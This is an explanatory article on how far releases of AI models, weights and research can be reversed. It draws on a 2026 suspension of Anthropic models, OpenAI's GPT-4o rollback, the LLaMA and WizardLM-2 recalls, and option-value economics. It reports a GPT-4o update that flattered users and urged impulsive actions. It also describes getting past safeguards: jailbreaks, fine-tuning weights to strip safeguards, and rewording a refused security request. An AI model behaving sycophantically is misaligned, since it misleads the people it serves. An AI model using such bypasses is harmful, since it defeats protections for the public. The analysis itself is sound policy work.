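# Reversibility of decisions to publish or withhold AI research and model weights

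## What can and cannot be undone after a release

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) must decide whether to publish each model and research result, withhold it, or widen access in stages. They can reverse only some of these decisions. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off in an evening, but once it posts the model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies on other people's machines. Much the same is true of a research paper or a note on a security flaw once readers have it. A decision counts as irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it takes far more effort or money than making it did. Reversibility matters when deciding how openly to publish, because developers often learn what a model does only after people have started using it.

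The downloadable file holds the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The developer produces the weights through training, in which software adjusts the numbers over a vast number of examples. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power, but copying the finished weights only requires downloading them. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

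How much of a release a publisher can reverse depends on whether it can stop new people from getting access, recover the copies already distributed, and undo the effects of past use. It may well be able to do the first but neither of the others.

### The forms a release can take

Under hosted access, the model runs on the provider's computers. Users send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another) and receive only the answers. The provider can monitor use, change the model, close accounts or end the service. Unless someone has stolen the weights, there are no outside copies to recover. But users keep the answers they have received, which may include working code, medical advice or a list of vulnerabilities in someone's software.

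Hosting a model does not prevent misuse, but it gives the provider a chance to respond on discovering it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, noted in a 2024 report on published weights that users also get around the safeguards of closed models. Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful tasks or leave it unable to perform them. Some users defeat them with a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests so that the model does not refuse, and others retrain the model through the API.

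A gated download falls between hosting and open publication. The developer sends out the weights themselves, but only to people it has vetted, usually researchers who accept terms of use. It can stop approving applicants at any time, but it can only ask existing recipients to delete their copies and trust them to do so. If even one recipient shares the weights, people the developer never vetted can get them.

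In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. NTIA lists three consequences. First, people can customise the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data), which costs far less than training one from scratch. They can add a language the developer neglected, or remove the safeguards and share the result. Second, the developer can no longer control or see what users do with the model. Third, people can run the model on their own hardware, so a hospital or a bank need not send confidential records to an outside company. Running models locally is a large part of why people want open weights, but it also prevents anyone from monitoring their use.

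Taking a model down from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Some developers release models without using a central site. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so no single party can stop the sharing. Removal may still slow the spread of a model that is unpopular or hard to run. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, told NTIA that most things posted online stay obscure unless platforms help people find them. NTIA added that very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive takedown requests.

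Research papers describe methods, whereas model weights are a working system. A journal can retract a paper and an online archive can mark it withdrawn, but readers keep their copies and what they have learned. This is partly offset by the delay before anyone can use a published method, since building a working system from it takes skill, data and often a lot of computing power.

Findings, such as a new software vulnerability or jailbreak, are shorter than model weights and usually quicker to use. Nobody can recall them either, but unlike weights, they can become obsolete. If the software's maker fixes a vulnerability and users install the fix, knowing about it no longer helps an attacker much. This depends on someone being able to change every copy of the flawed software or model, which is easy for a hosted model and close to impossible for one whose weights have been published.

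### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: nineteen days off

The most complete withdrawal of a hosted model so far took place in June 2026. The US company Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June, and both were offline by the night of Friday 12 June. Fable 5 had been released to the general public with heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

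According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government's order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day. It was an export control that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models running. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than at chips.

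The switch worked within hours, but everyone lost access, including American users, whom the government had not meant to cut off.

Officials gave no details of their concern in the letter. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to point out several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model refused a request to review code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. Stanciuc mentions a separate jailbreak that a well-known figure had posted on X on 10 June.

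Anthropic objected that the finding was too minor to justify a recall. Its staff ran the same tests on weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that these found the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tried could also produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but about 100 security professionals, including former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, also opposed the order and published an open letter on 15 June calling on the government to reverse it.

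Access was restored in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own products, with the big cloud platforms to follow. Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the company announced the return. The Commerce Department had attached conditions, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to look for security risks and deal with them, and to help work out standards for later models.

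Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says it stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 now rejects harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and the older Opus 4.8 answers those instead. The press had already published the technique, and nobody could undo that. But every running copy of Fable 5 was on machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so one change protected them all. If the weights had been public, anyone with an old copy would have kept a model on which the technique still worked.

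Users kept whatever Fable 5 had told them in the three days before the shutdown. Anthropic requires customer data for the model to be retained for 30 days, which lets its staff check past use for abuse. They can find a misused answer and perhaps ban the account, but they cannot take the answer back.

Much of the disruption fell on customers. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports British MP Al Carns's complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost Fable 5. Nolan gives no figures and no example of a hospital service failing as a result, and many users presumably fell back on Anthropic's older models, which were still running. Birchall (2026), in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*, calls foreign businesses "collateral damage" in a quarrel between Washington and one company, and puts the number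 of Anthropic's business customers at more than 300,000.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A year earlier, OpenAI had voluntarily reversed a release. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

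Staff watched the early use for two days. By Sunday they were sure something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a hosted model receives before each conversation. This immediately softened much of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days from first rollout to full reversal.

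This case is useful for judging irreversible releases because OpenAI had tested the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the model. A few expert testers said that the behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision. Training probably contributed to the problem, because OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to agreement. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the fault became clear only when the public used the model with all the changes combined.

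OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first notice about the rollback, says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and acknowledges that sycophantic conversations can cause distress. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the update as endorsing harmful ideas. Restoring the old version limited the harm, but it did nothing for people who had already acted on bad advice, and OpenAI could not make users forget their conversations. Nobody has published a count of people harmed in those five days, so the extent of the remaining harm is unknown.

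OpenAI had also kept the earlier version and the machines to run it on, so it could move every user back without asking. By contrast, each person who downloads or fine-tunes a published model decides whether to go back to an earlier version, and some will prefer the faulty one.

### LLaMA and WizardLM-2: trying to recall weights

In February 2023 Meta offered researchers the code and weights of a language model called LLaMA, but said it would approve applicants case by case. On 3 March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon available through various torrents, the files that start a BitTorrent download. One person filed a request on Meta's GitHub page asking the company to add a torrent link there.

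After the leak, Meta could still reject applicants, but anyone it rejected could download the same file elsewhere, then tamper with it and deploy it as they pleased, as Fortune (2023) observed. Meta said it would continue its open research practices despite the leak.

US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley thought Meta should have foreseen the leak. In a letter of 6 June 2023, which appears in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they asked how the company had assessed the risk before release and what it had done to prevent abuse. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes their view that such models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". They were right about permanence but had less evidence of harm. Three months after the leak, their passage about spammers and cybercriminals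 described what "is easy to imagine". Meta certainly lost control over who used LLaMA and on what terms. Any further harm fell on victims of misuse who had no part in the release, while researchers whom Meta would have turned away got a model to work with.

WizardLM-2 is a clearer test than LLaMA of whether released weights can be recalled. LLaMA's weights leaked against its owner's wishes, but Microsoft published WizardLM-2 itself and then tried to take it back. A Microsoft research team released the weights of this family of language models for open download on 15 April 2024 and removed them within about a day. The team explained on X that it had missed a toxicity test, a check of how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text, which Microsoft required before release. Other people had already downloaded the files by then. They reposted them on Hugging Face under their own accounts,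 so the model remained available.

It would be hard to recall a model faster than Microsoft did. Its team noticed the error sooner than OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy, and it removed everything it controlled. Both companies had released a model after incomplete testing. OpenAI could fix the mistake for every user, but Microsoft could fix it only for people who had not yet downloaded the model and did not know where else to find it. The stakes were probably low in Microsoft's case, since the missing test was for offensive language, which many other open models could already produce. But the recall would have been just as incomplete if the missing test had been for biological weapons.

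NTIA noted that most research on what models can do uses models that have already been released, so the evidence that would justify withholding one may arrive only after its release. A developer can still restrict access to a hosted model at that point, but it cannot recall published weights.

### What withholding leaves behind

Withholding is reversible in the narrow sense that a developer that has kept its weights private can still publish them later. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for most of 2019 and then released it. But other people act during the delay.

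The Fable 5 suspension, which in effect withheld two models from the world for nineteen days, gives some idea of what cannot be undone after a model is withheld. The security professionals argued in their letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" while adversaries kept building. Restoring a defender's tools in July does not undo a break-in that happened in June. It is less clear how much defenders lost. Anthropic maintained that weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. If so, the order had little justification, but defenders could also do much of that work with the models they still had. The loss was more serious for holders of Mythos 5, because they had no equivalent to a model that Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

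Stan also reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI was filling the gap with its own model, GLM-5.2. A short absence could give a rival a lasting lead, because a business that rebuilds its tools around the rival's model during an outage has little reason to rebuild them again when the outage ends. This was still a worry rather than a measured loss when the letter appeared, three days into the suspension, because it was too early to know which customers had left for good.

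Customers' dependence on hosted models is better documented. A provider that hosts its model can withdraw it, and a government with authority over the provider can order it to do so, which leaves every customer who builds on the model exposed to both. European institutions had long known about this exposure. The EU gets more than 80% of its digital technology from outside the bloc, according to European Commission and Parliament figures that Nolan and Birchall both cite. Marc Warner, who heads the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken a US cut-off seriously until that weekend, and that customers had no ready alternative.

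That earlier confidence did not return when the service resumed on 1 July. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the episode a step towards making access cut-offs normal, and argued for European models and computing power. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that such control might give the United States more leverage for a while but later push its allies away from American AI. It is unclear whether they will move away. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 43% of UK organisations said that cost and performance still outweighed sovereignty when they decided where to run AI. The European Commission published its large package of measures on technological independence on 3 June, before the suspension, so the package was not a response to it.

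Individuals come to depend on hosted models too. In August 2025 OpenAI took GPT-4o offline when it launched GPT-5. Gizmodo reported that users who said they had formed an emotional connection with the old model protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI could restore the model only because it still had the weights. Users had no copy, so they could only complain. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, they could have kept running it whatever OpenAI decided. The permanence that makes open weights hard to recall also protects users from losing a model they depend on.

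| Form of release | Can the publisher stop new access? | Can it recover copies? | Can it undo effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes, within hours | No weights are out, barring theft; users keep the answers | No, but a fix protects all later use |
| Gated download | Yes, until one recipient leaks the file | Only if every recipient cooperates | No |
| Open-weight release | Only at its own download page | No | No, and a fix does not reach existing copies |
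| Research paper | Only at the journal or archive | No | No, though readers need time and means to apply it |
| Security finding | Only at the original posting | No | Not past attacks; a repair can blunt later ones |
| Withholding | Nothing to stop; it can still publish later | None are out | No: lost time stays lost, and rivals may keep what they gained |

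## How economics and management treat irreversible choices

Managers and economists had rules for irreversible choices long before the question of publishing model weights arose. Management writers have mostly asked how carefully to make such choices, while economists have asked whether to make them now or later and how much it is worth paying to learn more first.

### One-way and two-way doors

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, gave the best-known management rule for irreversible choices in his letter to shareholders for 2015, which divided decisions into one-way and two-way doors. A one-way door is an important decision that a company cannot undo, or almost cannot, and Bezos wanted managers to approach it slowly and consult widely. A two-way door is a decision they can reverse. He thought most decisions were two-way doors, and that one person with good judgment or a small group should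 make them quickly.

Bezos worried more about caution than haste. He wrote that as organisations grow, they tend to use the slow procedure for most decisions, including many they could easily reverse, and so run too few experiments and invent less. In Amazon's letter the following year, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he suggested making most decisions with about 70% of the information one would like to have.

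This is a reason for AI developers not to treat every hosted update like an open-weight release. OpenAI could return all its users to the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, so it would have made little sense to review that update for a year. But in a later Amazon letter, Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos as chief executive, describes a two-way door more strictly, as one that people can go back through with few or no consequences. By that standard, a hosted release is a two-way door only if it does little harm before the company notices the problem, and the GPT-4o update may not have been one.

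It can also be hard to tell whether a decision is reversible. Meta's gated release of LLaMA looked reversible until somebody leaked the weights.

In a footnote to Amazon's letter, Bezos called the opposite mistake, making one-way decisions too lightly, "less interesting" because companies that do it habitually fail before they get large. This reasoning works when a company bears the losses from its own mistakes. But if a developer publishes weights that help criminals defraud strangers, the strangers lose the money and the developer may keep growing. A careless publisher could therefore survive, unlike a careless retailer.

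Bezos's rule helps a developer decide how much to deliberate about a release, but it provides no way to compare the benefits of publishing now with those of learning more first.

### The value of waiting to learn

Economists analyze irreversible choices using option value, which is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the choice between preserving wild land and developing it. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied whether to build a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind risk.

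*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) describes a landowner who can preserve or develop a piece of land now. If they preserve it, they can choose again in a second period, when they will know what each use is worth, but if they develop it, they lose that second choice. Cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher by his own account, traditionally ignored the second choice. They averaged the future benefits of each use and picked the use with the higher total.

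Call the second-period benefit of preserved land A and that of developed land B, and write E for the average over all possible futures. The option value is then:

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

In the first term, the owner learns what has happened and picks the better use in each future. In the second, the owner has to pick the same use for every future. An owner who can adapt to the facts does at least as well on average as one who can't, so option value is never negative. It is zero if no information could change the owner's mind.

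Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a closely related idea to business investment in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In their simplest case, as Fisher presents it, a firm can build a factory but cannot recover the construction cost, and the price of the factory's product will permanently rise or fall next year. If the firm builds now, it earns a year of sales but will regret the factory if the price falls. If it waits a year, it gives up those sales and builds only if the price rises. The opportunity to build resembles a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* argues that firms can postpone most investment spending but cannot recover it once made.

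The same reasoning applies to a lab with a finished model. Publishing the weights is like developing the land, while hosting the model is like preserving the land, because the lab can still publish later.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab must choose between publishing a model's weights and hosting it over two periods. The invented numbers here cover benefits and harms to everyone, including the lab. An openly released model yields 10 in each period, because people can adapt it and run it privately. A hosted model yields 6. There is a 20% probability that the model is dangerous in a way nobody has noticed yet. If it is, open weights yield −25 in the second period, once people have worked out how to misuse them. Hosting still yields 6, because the lab can block the misuse.

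| Plan | Period one | Period two, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−25) = 3 | 13 |
| Host throughout | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Host, learn the truth, then decide | 6 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 | 15.2 |
| Host and learn the truth, but a rival publishes an equivalent model | 6 | 3 | 9 |

If the lab treats the decision as now or never, it will release the model, since releasing is worth 13 and never releasing is worth 12. It does better by hosting the model for one period and then publishing it only if it turns out to be safe. Waiting gives up 4 in the first period but avoids a 20% chance of losing 31, the difference between 6 and −25. Avoiding that risk is worth 6.2 on average, so waiting is better by 2.2.

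The prospect of learning also lowers the risk of danger the lab should accept. If the lab must decide now or never, releasing is better than hosting as long as the probability of danger is below about 23%. If it can wait and find out for certain, releasing now is best only when that probability is below about 13%. Between those figures, two labs that agree on every number could still act differently if only one accounts for what it would learn by waiting.

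Economists measure the gain from waiting in two ways. Arrow and Fisher's measure, often called quasi-option value, is the amount that learning adds if the lab waits. In this example, that is 15.2 − 12, or 3.2. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the difference between the best plan when waiting is possible and the best now-or-never plan, which is 15.2 − 13, or 2.2. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) shows that the two measures can differ when a project already looks worthwhile on average, as this release does by 1, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. Under Traeger's version of the rule, the lab should release now only if that gain of 1 exceeds the value of learning plus any value that delay would have without learning. Delay without learning adds nothing here, so the lab should wait, because 1 is less than 3.2.

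Real trials may reveal nothing. Suppose the lab either learns the truth during the hosted period or remains as uncertain as before. If it remains uncertain, it keeps hosting and ends up with 12. Waiting is therefore worth 12 plus 3.2 times the chance of learning the truth, and it beats release only if that chance is above 1 ÷ 3.2, or about 31%.

Safety tests are usually less conclusive than that, because a clean result may only mean that the testers missed a danger. Suppose the lab's trial never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a real danger, and the lab publishes after a clean result. The trial now has to detect a dangerous model about 65% of the time to be better than immediate release. OpenAI had a clean result of this sort for its GPT-4o update.

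A rival can make waiting worse than releasing now, even if the lab learns for certain whether its model is safe. Suppose another developer may publish an equivalent model in the second period whatever the lab does. If the model is safe, this changes nothing, since the lab would have published anyway. If it is dangerous, the harm happens even though the lab withholds it. When the rival is certain to publish, waiting is worth 9 and releasing now is worth 13. The two plans are worth the same when the rival's chance of publishing is about 35%, and above that the lab should release at once. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models in more detail how people acquire substitutes while a release is on hold.

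This last result depends heavily on when the harm begins. In the example it begins in period two, so an early release adds a period of benefit and no extra harm. If a dangerous open model instead yields −25 in both periods, releasing now is worth only 6, while waiting is still worth 9 even if the rival is certain to publish. A lab that cites its rivals as a reason to release therefore also has to show that a delay would not prevent much harm in the meantime.

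### When waiting does not pay

Waiting has no option value if nobody learns anything from it. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* argues that delaying an environmental decision gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. A lab that postpones a release "until we understand the risks" needs research or a trial under way that could improve its understanding. It should also be able to name a result that would change its decision.

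Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much can depend on the speed of that research. Gan studies a different kind of delay, in which a lab slows the development of new models to make time for safety work. The scenario relies on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements. Without protection, the final model's monthly risk of catastrophe would be about 57 times the permitted ceiling. Getting below the ceiling requires halving the risk nearly six times. If the lab devotes all its computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Gan notes that nobody has measured that productivity, so a regulator would have to promise a delay of fixed length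 without knowing how much it would reduce the risk.

A lab can also wait without ever meaning to decide. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a series of decisions is not automatically an option. To have an option, a company needs a credible right to act later, limited losses in the meantime and a meaningful decision at the end. A lab that hosts a model "for now", with no date or test for reconsidering, has in practice decided to host it throughout. In the worked example, that policy yields 12, although the lab may defend it with the argument for a policy that yields 15.2.

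Sometimes people can learn only by doing part of the thing they are unsure about, which economists call dependent learning. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company can deploy an AI system fully, run a limited pilot, or wait. A company that waits can watch the technology improve, but it learns nothing about how the system would work in its own organisation. It can learn this from a pilot, which costs money but does not commit the company to full deployment.

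Hosting a model can serve as a pilot for publishing it, since public use can expose faults that testing missed, as it did with GPT-4o. But the lab learns mostly about hosted use, and much less about what people would do if they could fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards or run it where nobody can monitor them. It can ask its own staff or hired experts to attack the weights in private, though they will try only the attacks they think of. A hosted model could have millions of users and still give the lab less than a 31% chance of discovering what would go wrong with open weights. On the example's numbers, that would be too low to justify delaying publication to host the model first, unless the private attacks raised the chance substantially.

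David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, businesses and users have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. He advised choosing technologies whose faults people can discover early and correct cheaply.

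Hosted access fits this advice better than open release does, but Collingridge's dilemma also affects hosting over time. A provider can always technically switch off a hosted model, but doing so becomes more disruptive as hospitals and businesses come to depend on it. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 after three days, under an order that might have been very hard to carry out after three years of use.

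Delay can also cause irreversible losses. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a simple exercise on climate policy, in which waiting means emitting more carbon dioxide while scientists refine their estimates. Waiting can be the best policy if they learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but cutting emissions now is better if they learn slowly and a tipping point may be close. A lab that withholds a model faces a similar tradeoff between what it learns by waiting and what others lose in the meantime. If the model would have helped defenders find a flaw, a month's delay matters little if attackers need a year to find it, but a great deal if they need a week.

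Economists have also disagreed about how widely the basic result applies. Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a road. For choices of degree, Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of learning can lead people to commit to either more or less at the start. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) discusses one of Epstein's examples, in which a firm buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers cannot easily replace machines, a firm that expects to learn the price buys more machinery at the start, because otherwise it could not expand if the price turned out to be high.

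Narain and colleagues think such cases look like exceptions only because economists had defined flexibility too narrowly. They found two real exceptions and judged both unusual. In a follow-up, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005), they report that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

Publishing a particular set of weights is close to all or nothing, so the original result applies fairly directly. Epstein's machinery example still shows that doing the least now does not always keep the most choices open. Security teams that have practised with a powerful model may respond better when attackers get a similar one, so early access could leave them more choices than waiting would.

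### What precaution adds

The precautionary principle addresses some of the same problems as option value but sometimes leads to different advice. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective action against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Both approaches favor preserving wild land, because doing so is cautious and leaves time to learn. They can conflict when a precaution is expensive, because a government might save money by waiting to see whether the precaution is needed.

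*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) examines that conflict by comparing two societies that use a possibly toxic product. Both face the same risk, and in both, past use adds to future damage, but only one expects scientists to learn more about the harm. That society has a reason to use more of the product now, since it can cut back if the news is bad. It also has a reason to use less, because adjusting its later use to what scientists find makes its future more uncertain, and it may want to protect itself early.

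Gollier and colleagues find that the prospect of better information justifies earlier precaution only if "prudence", the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier, is more than twice as strong as aversion to risk. They call the conditions for this quite restrictive but plausible. The expectation of further research is therefore a weak argument by itself for either taking a precaution or postponing one.

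Their model fits a long series of releases better than a single one. Each published model adds to the stock of tools that anyone can use, much as each year's emissions add to the carbon dioxide in the air. A government setting policy for the whole series has to decide how much to allow at each step, which it can't work out by analyzing a simple choice between one release and none.

Precautions can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad, who observed that a company cannot instantly undo its investment in pollution-control equipment if it later learns that the pollution does little damage. Withholding a model can also be hard to reverse, for instance if the lab disbands the team that prepares open releases.

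The idea that both an activity and the precautions against it can have irreversible effects is central to *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He rejects the strongest form of the precautionary principle, in which the mere possibility of harm is enough to stop an activity. Stopping can also cause harm, so a government that applied the principle consistently would have to forbid every course of action, including doing nothing. Sunstein defends a narrower rule, under which regulators should be willing to pay to keep the ability to prevent a harm if it would be irreversible and they expect to learn more. The amount should depend on how likely and serious the harm is and on what the precaution costs.

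Sunstein's version suits AI releases better, because almost every publication is irreversible and most are harmless. The stakes with WizardLM-2 were low, so it would have been worth giving up only a little to avoid Microsoft's mistake, but it would have been worth giving up much more to avoid releasing a model that gave useful help with biological weapons.

### Buhai's model of patches and pivots

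*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) uses option theory to explain why AI companies often go quiet for a while, issue a run of small updates and occasionally launch something very different. The small updates, which Buhai calls patches, include fine-tuning, price changes and speed improvements, and are cheap and easy to reverse. A pivot is a larger change, such as a new base model, and costs more to make and to undo.

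The model treats the company's technical condition and reputation as one number, which only the company observes and which drifts at random. If the number falls to a lower trigger, the company pays for a patch that resets it to a better level. If it rises to an upper trigger, the company pays for a pivot, which resets it to a different target. Between the triggers the company leaves its product alone, because a change would not repay the fixed cost. At each trigger, carrying on is worth exactly as much as making the change and paying for it:

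value at the trigger = value at the target − cost of the change

The company also chooses how often to publish performance and safety results, and customers adopt the product once they think well enough of it. Buhai finds that short, announced pauses in publishing around the triggers stop the company from wavering between acting and waiting. Buhai also predicts that companies will publish fewer results just before a major release and then many at once at the release.

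Reversibility matters most in the part of the model about debt. The owners of an indebted company may put off an expensive pivot if some of the benefits would go to its lenders. Buhai shows that the value lost this way cannot exceed the expected cost, in today's money, of making the hardest change after lenders or a buyer take over. If they could make that change cheaply, debt would do little damage. Buhai therefore suggests certifying companies that can demonstrate a quick rollback and can replace one part of a system without disturbing the rest.

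That proposal could help the public too, since OpenAI needed such tools to restore the old GPT-4o. The model also supports Bezos's advice to make reversible changes often and save the slow procedure for irreversible ones. But it is a theory of when a company should act, and Buhai has not yet tested its predictions. It covers a single company and leaves competition between companies to later work. "Reversible" largely means cheap for a new owner to change. The company still controls the product even after a pivot, so neither category describes a release that puts permanent copies on other people's computers.

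Buhai measures welfare as the company's value plus the benefit to its customers. This leaves out other people, such as someone who loses their savings to a fraud that the AI model made easier. The omission affects the policy advice, because brief silences before a major release do no harm by this measure and may raise total welfare. But those are the weeks when safety results would be most useful to the people left out. Buhai recommends limiting the silences, making companies announce them and staggering them across the industry, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

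A lab that leaves out harm to the public may also publish at once when waiting would be better overall. Suppose the lab in the worked example bears none of the harm from a dangerous release and counts that outcome as 0 instead of −25. It would value immediate release at 18 and waiting at 15.2, so it would publish at once, even though waiting would be better by 2.2 for everyone taken together.

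## The case for keeping the power to withdraw a model

OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that a developer should be careful about giving up its power to withdraw a highly capable model, because it cannot foresee everything the model will do and should still be able to act when it finds out. Academic researchers have taken this argument further. Neither company objects to open weights in general.

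### OpenAI's reasons for hosting GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research. Few organisations could have run such large and expensive models themselves, so an API would serve smaller businesses better. An API would also make it easier to respond to misuse. Because the company could not predict how people would use the models, "it feels inherently safer to release them via an API" and widen access over time than to publish a model whose access it could not adjust.

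OpenAI started with a private trial and reviewed each customer's application before it went live. It said it would cut off uses such as harassment, spam and fake grassroots campaigns. It was most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of whatever text they liked. It expected to revise its categories as it gained experience.

In a comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, and OpenAI would never have seen them. So a provider can find and remove serious misusers, but it is unclear how much this set the hackers back, since they could try another model. OpenAI expected the then-leading capabilities to spread widely eventually, but thought a developer could use limited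 access to warn operators of critical infrastructure and give them time to prepare.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) developed this practice into a general approach in *Structured Access*, in which a developer lets people use a model through a controlled interaction. Some controls govern who may use the model and for what. Others stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own copy. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that print DNA on request and screen each order because a customer could in theory use the DNA to make a weapon.

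A model's weights are both information that people can copy and a tool they can use. Shevlane argues that developers who publish only part of the information cannot separate good uses from bad ones, because users end up knowing either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies, but users could find substitutes online.

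Hosting avoids this problem by letting people use the tool without having the information needed to recreate it. If a capability turns out to be harmful, the developer can remove it and leave the rest available.

### Amodei's position in July 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried for years about losing this control. According to Senator Blumenthal's office, he told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that open models were heading down "a very dangerous path" as they grew, and that a model released without controls was "entirely out of your hands".

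His later position is more qualified. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) responded to reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one it trains in secret.

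His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious flaws in their goals. He thinks open models may carry more of this risk because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". Banning American businesses from using them would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

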